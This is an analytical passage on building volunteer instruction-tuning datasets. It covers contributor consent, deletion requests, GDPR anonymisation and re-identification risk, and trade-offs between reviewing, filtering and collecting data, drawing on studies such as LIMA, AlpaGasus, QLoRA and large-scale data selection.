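Open Assistant's volunteers knew they were writing for a public dataset, and WildChat's users twice agreed to share their conversations, but probably few of them expected a stranger's software to search the web for their names. Zaman and Garimella were more specific with their donors, who knew that the research was about what AI systems can infer from their histories. The researchers kept the conversations within their team and say they will not release them, so other researchers cannot use them.

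*sharetrawl* (2026) contains 244,484 chatbot conversations that people had shared through public links. Its maintainers search web archives, code sites and forums for these conversations and copy them without asking. A shared link is a much weaker sign of agreement than WildChat's two confirmations, because someone may have posted it just to show a few colleagues a funny answer.

### What happens to a deletion request

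*sharetrawl* has an unusually thorough removal process. Somebody who wants a conversation removed posts its link on the dataset's discussion page. The next weekly update omits the conversation and erases the repository's earlier versions, so nobody can retrieve it from there. The maintainers keep only a hash of the link. Everyone who downloads the dataset must agree to delete any conversation the maintainers tell them has been removed.

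The process still depends on people discovering they are in the collection and finding the old link. Posting that link on a public page also draws attention to the conversation for up to a week. After that, the maintainers have to trust everyone who holds a copy.

Maintainers who approve each access request by hand at least know whom to notify when they remove a prompt. Open Assistant's maintainers can't notify everyone who has a copy, because anyone can download the files without asking. Copies also end up in other datasets, so removing a prompt from the original would not remove it from the Olmo 3 training data.

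The *sharetrawl* card has no rule for models already trained on the data. Deleting a conversation from a file doesn't change a model's weights. Training again without it would remove its influence, but few developers would do that for one conversation. Contributors can realistically expect, at most, that the next model won't use it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reflects some of these limits. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. An organisation that must erase personal data it has published has to take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to tell others who are using it. Before anyone contributes, a project should explain in plain words that it can remove their text from future versions but can't recall copies others already have.

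### When European law counts the text as personal data

The GDPR applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. Removing names isn't enough to make text anonymous, because the test includes any means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time involved. A web search that costs $4 and takes minutes makes it harder for text to qualify as anonymous than it was in 2023.

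In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), information can count as anonymous either because it doesn't relate to an individual at all or because nobody can identify the individual it concerns. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, following a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation that holds it and anonymous for another.

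As long as the Open Assistant project could match user codes to accounts, the messages were personal data for the project. A developer who has only the public files has a stronger case that they are anonymous, but that case fails for any message that leads to a real person, such as a vet in Wrennick. And when anyone can download a file, it is hard to argue that no recipient has the means to identify the people in it. Chat logs with permanent user codes are therefore best treated as personal data. A single question about why the sky is blue, with no code attached, is probably anonymous.

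This test doesn't cover trait guessing well. A model's guess that a writer is a Nigerian woman doesn't identify her, so the text could be legally anonymous and still reveal something she preferred to keep private. The criteria in the EU regulators' 2014 opinion, which the new guidelines will replace, included whether someone could infer information about a person, as well as whether they could single out the person or link records.

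The EDPB also drafted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for companies that copy public text to train AI. A company that relies on its legitimate interests has to show that it needs the personal data and that people's rights don't outweigh those interests. The EDPB suggests filtering out some kinds of data and avoiding sites that clearly object. The company may not have to inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort. A company that gathered shared chats the way *sharetrawl* does would have to meet these conditions even though the links were public.

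None of this is final. The consultation on the anonymisation guidelines closed on 30 October 2026. On 21 October, EU governments agreed their position on a separate plan to amend the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They would also clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details with codes that somebody can still trace back. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, and the current definition applies until a new law passes.

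Whatever the final wording of the EDPB's guidelines, a project can't decide once and for all that its dataset is anonymous. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) recommends rechecking anonymised datasets from time to time, because the tools for identifying people improve. It is unclear who would do that for a volunteer project that has closed.

### Ways to reduce the risk

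The easiest change is to give each contributor a new code in every conversation and keep the table that connects the codes private. The vet's prompts would then appear to come from four people. Maintainers could still trace a spammer or delete everything by someone who withdraws. Outside developers could no longer look for one author's repeated errors or planted messages, so they would have to rely on the project to do it. Publishing each author's message count instead wouldn't be safe, because an unusual total, like the 3,684 misformatted entries from one Aya contributor, would link that author's conversations just as a fixed code does.

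An attacker can still link some conversations by the same person when the codes are fresh. When Pham and colleagues grouped WildChat conversations by author without using codes, they scored roughly 0.4–0.5 on a measure similar to F1, against 0.1–0.3 for crude baselines. An attacker would make many mistakes this way, but none when linking by a permanent code. Someone trustworthy also needs to keep the private table, including after the project ends. Fresh codes can't protect files that people have already downloaded.

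A project could also limit how many messages it publishes per person. But the country and gender results suggest that the limit would have to be low, perhaps a dozen messages, which would exclude most of what the busiest volunteers wrote. In a language with one or two writers, it could exclude nearly the whole dataset. Splitting a long history under new codes seems better than discarding most of it.

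Rewriting can remove clues that codes leave untouched. In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) used a language model to replace names and numbers in customer-service conversations with invented ones. This removed 99% of the labelled identifiers, compared with 56% for Presidio, and barely changed the topics. Preserving the topics keeps the data useful, but it would also let someone recognise, for example, a beekeeping vet.

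*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a method that hides identifying clues, writes replacements and tests the results against a simulated attacker. On real interviews, AURA led to fewer identifications than the other methods compared, excluding those with formal privacy guarantees. At similar privacy, it also kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful information than an earlier rewriting method.

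Replacing a town name such as Wrennick with another makes an instruction dataset only slightly less useful, as long as the response changes too. Rewriting whole messages reduces its usefulness more, because the text is then partly machine-written. A project would do better to rewrite only the messages that need it.

Restricting access protects people without changing the text. Zaman and Garimella recommend secure systems for approved researchers, with agreements that forbid identifying or profiling anyone. *sharetrawl* uses a lighter version, with manual approval and a ban on commercial use. A signed agreement won't stop a determined stalker who gets access, but it keeps out casual visitors.

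Restricting access would also have removed Dolly's main attraction, which was that any company could use it without asking. For prompts that volunteers invented for the public, new codes and a good filter are probably enough. But donated chat logs contain real troubles and other people's names, so the loss of openness is worth accepting for them.

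## How much to collect and how much to discard

An hour that a volunteer spends reviewing is an hour not spent writing. Suppose a project has H hours of volunteer time, an item takes w hours to write, and k people each spend r hours reviewing it. The number of items it can collect is:

n = H / (w + k r)

Suppose volunteers give 10,000 hours, or 600,000 minutes. Writing an item takes 10 minutes, a review takes one minute, and 10% of submissions are spam. The reviewers are those of the earlier spam calculation, each right 80% of the time and deciding by majority. (All these numbers are assumptions.)

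| Reviews per item | Items written | Good items kept | Spam kept | Spam as a share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 54,000 | 6,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 54,500 | 39,300 | 1,090 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 46,200 | 37,200 | 480 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 40,000 | 33,900 | 230 | 0.7% |

Reviewing each item three times leaves the dataset with 5,500 fewer pieces of spam but about 16,800 fewer good items, or about three good items lost for each piece of spam removed. Volunteers don't have time to write 12,500 of those good items, and reviewers wrongly reject the other 4,300. If the project goes from three reviews to five, it loses about 13 good items for each additional piece of spam removed.

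Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a piece of spam harms the model compared with how much another good item helps it. If the model has already learned nearly everything it can from this kind of example, losing good items does very little harm, and even using five reviews sacrifices little.

A project can do better than the options in the table by asking a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time. The verdicts are the same as with three reviewers on every item, but an item needs only 2.32 reviews on average. Volunteers then have time to write about 48,700 items, of which the project keeps 39,300 good ones and about 510 pieces of spam. That is as many good items as with a single reviewer, and less than half the spam.

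Reviewing takes up a larger share of the total time when items are quick to write. If volunteers write only prompts, at two minutes each, three one-minute reviews per item cut the total from 300,000 to 120,000. If they write researched replies that take half an hour, the same reviews cut it only from 20,000 to about 18,200. But a one-minute review can catch an advertisement and not much else. If each of the three reviewers spends 15 minutes checking facts, the project has time for only about 10,900 of the original ten-minute items.

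### What the formula leaves out

Volunteers' hours aren't interchangeable, but the formula treats them as if they were. Open Assistant's volunteers wrote far more prompts than anyone wanted to answer, and someone who enjoys ranking replies might leave if asked to write replies instead. The formula also counts ten minutes for every piece of spam, though an advertisement takes seconds to post and the spammer would never have spent that time on useful work.

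The table also omits some benefits of reviews, such as rankings for training a reward model and early warnings to contributors who have misunderstood the task.

The biggest simplification is treating every good item as equally valuable. The fortieth question about boiling eggs adds much less to a dataset than the first question in Sindhi. Researchers have tried to measure the value of extra examples by training models on datasets of different sizes and quality.

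### Small datasets in 2023

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument for a small dataset in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, 200 they wrote themselves, and 50 adapted from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They liked LIMA's response at least as much as that of OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65% of cases and that of GPT-4 in 43%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

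LIMA and Alpaca differ in content as well as size, so this comparison can't show which mattered. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran separate tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading the responses from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a grade about half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Increasing the number of filtered answers up to 16-fold didn't raise the grade further.

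Besides removing bad answers, the filter dropped any outside the range of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and any written in the first person. Part of the half point may therefore come from length and style, which ChatGPT could have scored higher regardless of quality.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the plateau occurs because a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use. Another of their results fits this explanation: adding just 30 conversations to the 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in test chats from 45.2% to 76.1%. Those 30 examples of something missing from the training set helped more than thousands of additional examples of what the model could already do.

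LIMA depended on substantial human effort, some of it from outside Zhou's team. The Stack Exchange answers had community scores of at least 10, and wikiHow's editors moderate its articles heavily, so many people had reviewed this text before the team used it. A project with 10,000 hours could spend ten hours on each of 1,000 examples, but Zhou and colleagues warn that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

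In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to score each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples for accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They trained one 13-billion-parameter model on the selected examples and another on the full set, and three people compared the two on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the selected examples won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times.

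Chen and colleagues also trained a model on 9,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. It did worse than the one trained on the selected examples, so the gain didn't come just from training on less data. They then varied the amount while keeping the quality fixed, using 3,000, 6,000 or all 9,000 of the selected examples. The largest set did best on all four test sets. More good data was still helping at a size where LIMA's results had levelled off, possibly because many Alpaca responses are very short and the prompts are more varied.

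Models trained on the full dataset scored about two points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, at both model sizes. Models trained on the selected examples scored higher on the other three benchmarks, but by less than a point each.

The same method worked on text that people had written. Filtering by ChatGPT's scores kept only 2,996 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, and models trained on these did better in Chen and colleagues' comparisons than models trained on all of Dolly. Discarding four-fifths of Dolly makes sense for a developer who downloads it free, but the people who collect such data can't recover the time spent writing the items they discard. If each item took ten minutes, the project has used 50 minutes of writing for every item it keeps. The smaller dataset saves little money in training, since the smaller AlpaGasus model cost $4.78 to train instead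 of $27.31.

### A small part of Open Assistant against FLAN

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, used volunteers' text to train a family of chatbots called Guanaco. From each Open Assistant conversation tree they took only the top-ranked reply at every level, which left 9,209 examples. They compared this with a 450,000-example sample of FLAN v2, a collection of academic language tasks fitted into templates. The table shows results for 65-billion-parameter models:

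| Training data | Chat quality, as a share of ChatGPT's score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant, top-ranked replies | 99.3% | 62.2 |
| FLAN v2 | 48.4% | 63.9 |
| No fine-tuning | not tested | 63.4 |

GPT-4 judged chat quality on only 80 prompts, but a gap this large is hard to explain by chance. Dettmers and colleagues conclude that data quality is far more important than dataset size. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because FLAN and Open Assistant contain different kinds of examples. FLAN's are exercises such as classifying a sentence, often with very short answers, and a model trained on them learns to give short answers.

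The models also differed less in the amount of data they trained on than in the size of their datasets. By the published settings, the FLAN model trained for 2,500 steps on 64 examples at a time, so it trained on at most 160,000 examples. The Open Assistant model went through its 9,209 examples about three times.

Dettmers and colleagues also varied size alone, by cutting three large datasets down to 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 examples. Adding data or training for longer raised MMLU scores by at most half a point, whereas switching datasets changed them by 1.5 to 8 points. Their heading for this result uses the word "suitability", which is more accurate than "quality" because Open Assistant suited chat while FLAN suited exams.

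### Two Falcon models

Kilcher and colleagues trained two versions of Falcon-40B, an open model with 40 billion parameters. One used only top-ranked Open Assistant threads, and the other used a mixture of datasets. Each did better on some tests:

| Test | Top-ranked threads | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven language-understanding tests | 74.04 | 74.40 |
| Chat quality (Elo rating, judged by a model) | 1192 | 1053 |
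| OpenAI Evals, a set of varied tasks | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval, a programming test | 0.09 | 0.13 |

An Elo lead of 139 points means the first model should win about 69% of direct comparisons. But it clearly lost on OpenAI Evals and programming, and the first row is nearly a tie.

Too much else changed for this to be a test of strict filtering against loose filtering. The mixture had about 88,400 examples, of which only 29,899 came from Open Assistant. The rest included programming exercises, school mathematics, Dolly, and people's conversations with ChatGPT. The mixture's settings also apparently allowed second-ranked replies. The programming exercises alone might explain the HumanEval result.

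A fair test would use the same prompts twice, once with the top-ranked reply to each and once with a randomly chosen one. Open Assistant published everything needed to run this test.

In all three experiments, small, carefully chosen datasets did best in judgments of chat quality, while larger or broader ones did better on at least some tests of knowledge or skill. A project should therefore decide what its data is for before deciding how much to discard.

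### Larger experiments since 2025

Most of the early studies chose about 10,000 examples from a pool of at most 200,000. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the same methods work on pools of up to 5.8 million. In the main comparison they selected 326,000 examples to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. These are some of the results:

| How they chose the examples | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Reading (SQuAD) | Average of seven tests |
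|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to sample questions (RDS+) | 45.6 | 89.0 | 50.9 |
| By hand (the mix for Tülu 2, an open model) | 54.4 | 86.9 | 49.5 |
| At random, balanced across sources | 43.2 | 87.9 | 47.5 |
| Examples the model found most surprising | 5.6 | 80.3 | 36.6 |
| How much the prompt helps predict the response (IFD) | 57.4 | 17.0 | 35.7 |

Only two of the automatic methods beat balanced random selection. IFD produced the best chat score in the table but the worst reading score by a wide margin, so testing only chat would have hidden this weakness. Training on the most surprising examples gave very poor chat results, which makes sense if many of them contain errors, since researchers use a similar method to find errors.

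The winner, RDS+, selects training examples for relevance, not for the quality of their responses. It starts with sample questions of the kind the model should answer well. The model converts each question and each training example into a list of numbers, and RDS+ picks the examples whose numbers are most similar to those of the questions. In the main experiment the sample questions resembled the tests, but the average on this pool was almost as high (50.4) with questions from a different chat benchmark, Arena Hard.

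Ivison and colleagues then used Llama 3.1 8B and selected 939,000 examples from the pool behind Tülu 3, a later model, to match the size of the official Tülu 3 mix. RDS+ averaged 76.1, balanced random selection 74.7 and the official mix 73.3. This time, RDS+ with Arena Hard questions as its samples averaged only 67.3, although it had the best chat score. Selecting for relevance can do worse than random selection when the sample questions cover too narrow a range.

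These results give some support to collecting more data. Training on 326,000 well-chosen examples from the Tülu 2 pool worked as well as training on the whole pool, but Ivison and colleagues had to select more than a million to do better, far more than LIMA's 1,000.

These results don't show that a volunteer project can skip review, though. Random selection did well on pools of datasets that the Tülu developers had already picked and whose creators had mostly done some cleaning. The study didn't test random selection on unreviewed submissions full of advertisements.

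Two studies from 2026 support selection. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) proposes testing each example by whether showing it to a model makes other difficult tasks easier. It reports that models trained on the best 10% by this measure beat models trained on the full dataset in nearly every evaluation. Models trained on the 10% chosen by rival methods did too, which suggests that some of the gain came from cutting a repetitive dataset and would have appeared with almost any sensible selection.

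In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted examples by each simple measure of quality. To keep the amount of text constant, they divided the sorted examples into low, middle and high groups with roughly equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each group. The best predictor of usefulness was response ratio, which is higher when the answer makes up more of the text.

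That result may have as much to do with quantity as with quality. Developers often train a model only on the responses. If Necula and colleagues did the same, a group with longer answers contained more text to learn from, even with the same total number of tokens. Applying the measure to Dolly would also be risky, because summaries and questions about a Wikipedia passage have long prompts and short answers. A filter on response ratio would remove whole categories that Databricks had asked for.

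The source of the responses can matter too. In *WildChat-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) collected new responses to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 open models, then built a training mix that outperformed the Tülu 3 mix while using only 40% as many examples. Because the source of the text changed along with the amount, the improvement can't be attributed to size or filtering alone.

All these experiments used models that are fairly small by current standards, and most used datasets that were at least partly machine-written. None measured what a project would gain by moving volunteers' time from writing to reviewing.

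### What developers still take from volunteers

Open Assistant and Dolly together supplied half of the examples in Kilcher and colleagues' Falcon mixture, but Open Assistant and Aya together supply less than 5% of the Olmo 3 reasoning data. They contribute only prompts to the Olmo 3 data.

If that is how developers will use a new dataset, volunteers' time is better spent on prompts, which are also much quicker to write.

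Companies that need human-written responses for legal reasons would get nothing from such a project. A smaller set of carefully checked responses is more useful to them.

### What strict filtering removes

Average test scores reveal little about which items a filter removed. When Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT to filter Alpaca, they discarded 82% of the examples overall but 88% of those about programming, leaving 85 out of 718. They hadn't told ChatGPT to treat programming differently. The resulting model did as well as or better than the original on 22 of 29 skills but showed no advantage on coding questions. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the categories in balance.

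#### Rare languages

Aya's minimum of 50 contributions per language is a different kind of filter because it removes good and bad items together. Registered users spoke 134 languages, counting dialects, and the released dataset has 65. Each language left out had at most 49 items, so the rule removed at most about 3,400 items, compared with the 204,114 that Singh and colleagues released. The rule barely changed the dataset's size but may have greatly reduced the number of languages it covers, though some of the missing languages may have had no contributions at all.

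Aya set the minimum number of items per language partly to protect quality, but the number of items is a poor measure of quality. Zulu and Sindhi each met the minimum with a single writer, while a language with 45 items from five people who had corrected one another's work would have fallen short.

In a language that a model had barely seen in pretraining, 45 examples would probably improve it very little. LIMA's 30 conversations made a large difference, and Zhou and colleagues found that even six examples could determine whether a model managed a complicated format, but those results were in English, which the model already handled very well. The 45 examples could still be useful as a small test set, and releasing them in a separate file with a warning would have taken almost no effort.

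Aya had more success with accepting languages it hadn't planned for. The project first focused on 101 languages that an existing model supported. Wolof wasn't one of them, but it received enough contributions for Singh and colleagues to include it.

#### Unusual prompts

Reviewers make more mistakes on text that is unfamiliar to them. Suppose 10,000 good prompts include 200 in regional slang, and each reviewer recognises 98% of the ordinary prompts as good but only half of the slang prompts. A majority vote of three reviewers would remove about 12 ordinary prompts and 100 slang prompts. The project would lose half of its good slang prompts, but its overall loss of good prompts would be only 1.1%.

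Adding reviewers won't fix this and can make it worse, because majority voting strengthens whatever most reviewers tend to do, including their mistakes. If each reviewer has only a 40% chance of accepting a certain kind of prompt, a majority vote among three reviewers accepts 35% of those prompts, and a vote among five accepts 32%.

Open Assistant's reviewers rated prompts for creativity, based on how unlikely somebody was to ask the question. A project could give rejected prompts with high creativity ratings a second review, though nonsense would probably get high ratings too.

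#### Minority opinions

The same reasoning applies to opinions. Open Assistant told reviewers not to judge replies by their own beliefs, which is sensible but hard to do. In its guidelines, it also asked contributors to present at least two common viewpoints when answering a question of opinion. That makes the assistant less one-sided, but a reply could follow the guidelines and still leave out views that few people hold.

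Keeping only the top-ranked reply has a stronger effect. If volunteers split 60 to 40 on a hundred similar questions of taste and the larger group's favourite wins every time, a model trained only on winning replies gets a hundred examples of the majority's preference and none of the minority's. A developer wants to drop the minority answer about the boiling point of water, but dropping it on whether a poem should rhyme removes a real difference between people from the data.

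Nobody seems to have measured how many minority opinions these projects lost. Researchers could start with Open Assistant, because its files still contain the lower-ranked replies and many of the messages reviewers rejected.

### Alternatives to discarding

A majority vote turns three opinions into one decision and ignores how close the vote was. In the example with 46,200 items, the votes would divide like this:

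| Reviewers who accept the item | Items | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21,300 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 16,400 | 97.3% |
| 1 | 5,800 | 69.2% |
| 0 | 2,700 | 12.3% |

A majority vote discards the items in the last two rows, although more than two-thirds of those in the third row are good. Good items are so much more common than spam that an item in the third row is more likely to be good and misjudged by two reviewers than to be spam and misjudged by one.

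Whether to discard items with a single accepting vote depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If reviewers recognise 98% of good items but only 80% of spam, 3% of these single-vote items are good, and discarding them is right. A project can estimate its own percentage by having a careful reader check a hundred single-vote items.

If most of a sample of discarded items turn out to be good, the whole group is worth rechecking. Checking all 5,800 at five minutes each would take about 480 hours and could recover about 4,000 good items. Writing and reviewing 4,000 new ones would take nearly 870 hours.

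#### Repairing

Repairing an item makes sense whenever it takes less time than writing a replacement. If an editor needs four minutes and three reviewers then spend a total of three minutes checking the result, the repair takes seven minutes, compared with 13 for a new item. The advantage is greater for a rare language or an unusual prompt, because a replacement may never arrive. But editors can remove what made a contribution distinctive, and Aya's editors tended to make responses longer whether or not they needed it.

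Some faults aren't worth an editor's time. The advertisement for cheap followers contains nothing to repair.

#### Lowering the weight

Training doesn't have to treat every example equally. A developer can give each one a weight v and minimise the weighted average of the model's errors:

Total loss = (v₁ × loss₁ + v₂ × loss₂ + …) / (v₁ + v₂ + …)

An example with a weight of 0.5 has half as much influence on training as one with a weight of 1. A developer could use the shares in the last table as weights, so that an item with one accepting vote gets about 0.69 and one with none gets 0.12.

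Including only part of a dataset has a similar effect on average. For the Falcon mixture, Kilcher and colleagues used half of the ChatGPT conversations and half of one programming dataset, but all of their Open Assistant selection.

Low weights suit doubtful items better than clearly bad ones. A false explanation that appears in 20 replies can still influence the model a lot, even at a weight of 0.12. Weighting also doesn't protect privacy, since Marta Quill's phone number is just as public in an example with a low weight.

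#### Releasing the labels

Open Assistant released its labels, rankings and rejected messages, so developers could set their own standards for what to keep. Dettmers and colleagues kept only the best reply at each level, while the Falcon mixture used a looser rule.

When reviewers disagree about an item, it is best to publish it with their labels, because nobody knows what later developers will want. A researcher studying spam filters needs the spam, and someone building a Galician chatbot may prefer unreviewed prompts to none. Publishing the labels takes little extra work, since reviewers have already assigned them.

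Publishing doubtful messages with labels instead of discarding them shifts effort to the people who download the data. A safe default would therefore contain only accepted messages, with the doubtful ones in a separate file that people have to choose deliberately. But the project should delete or replace private details before publishing anything, because labeling a message as containing a phone number would also help strangers find the number.
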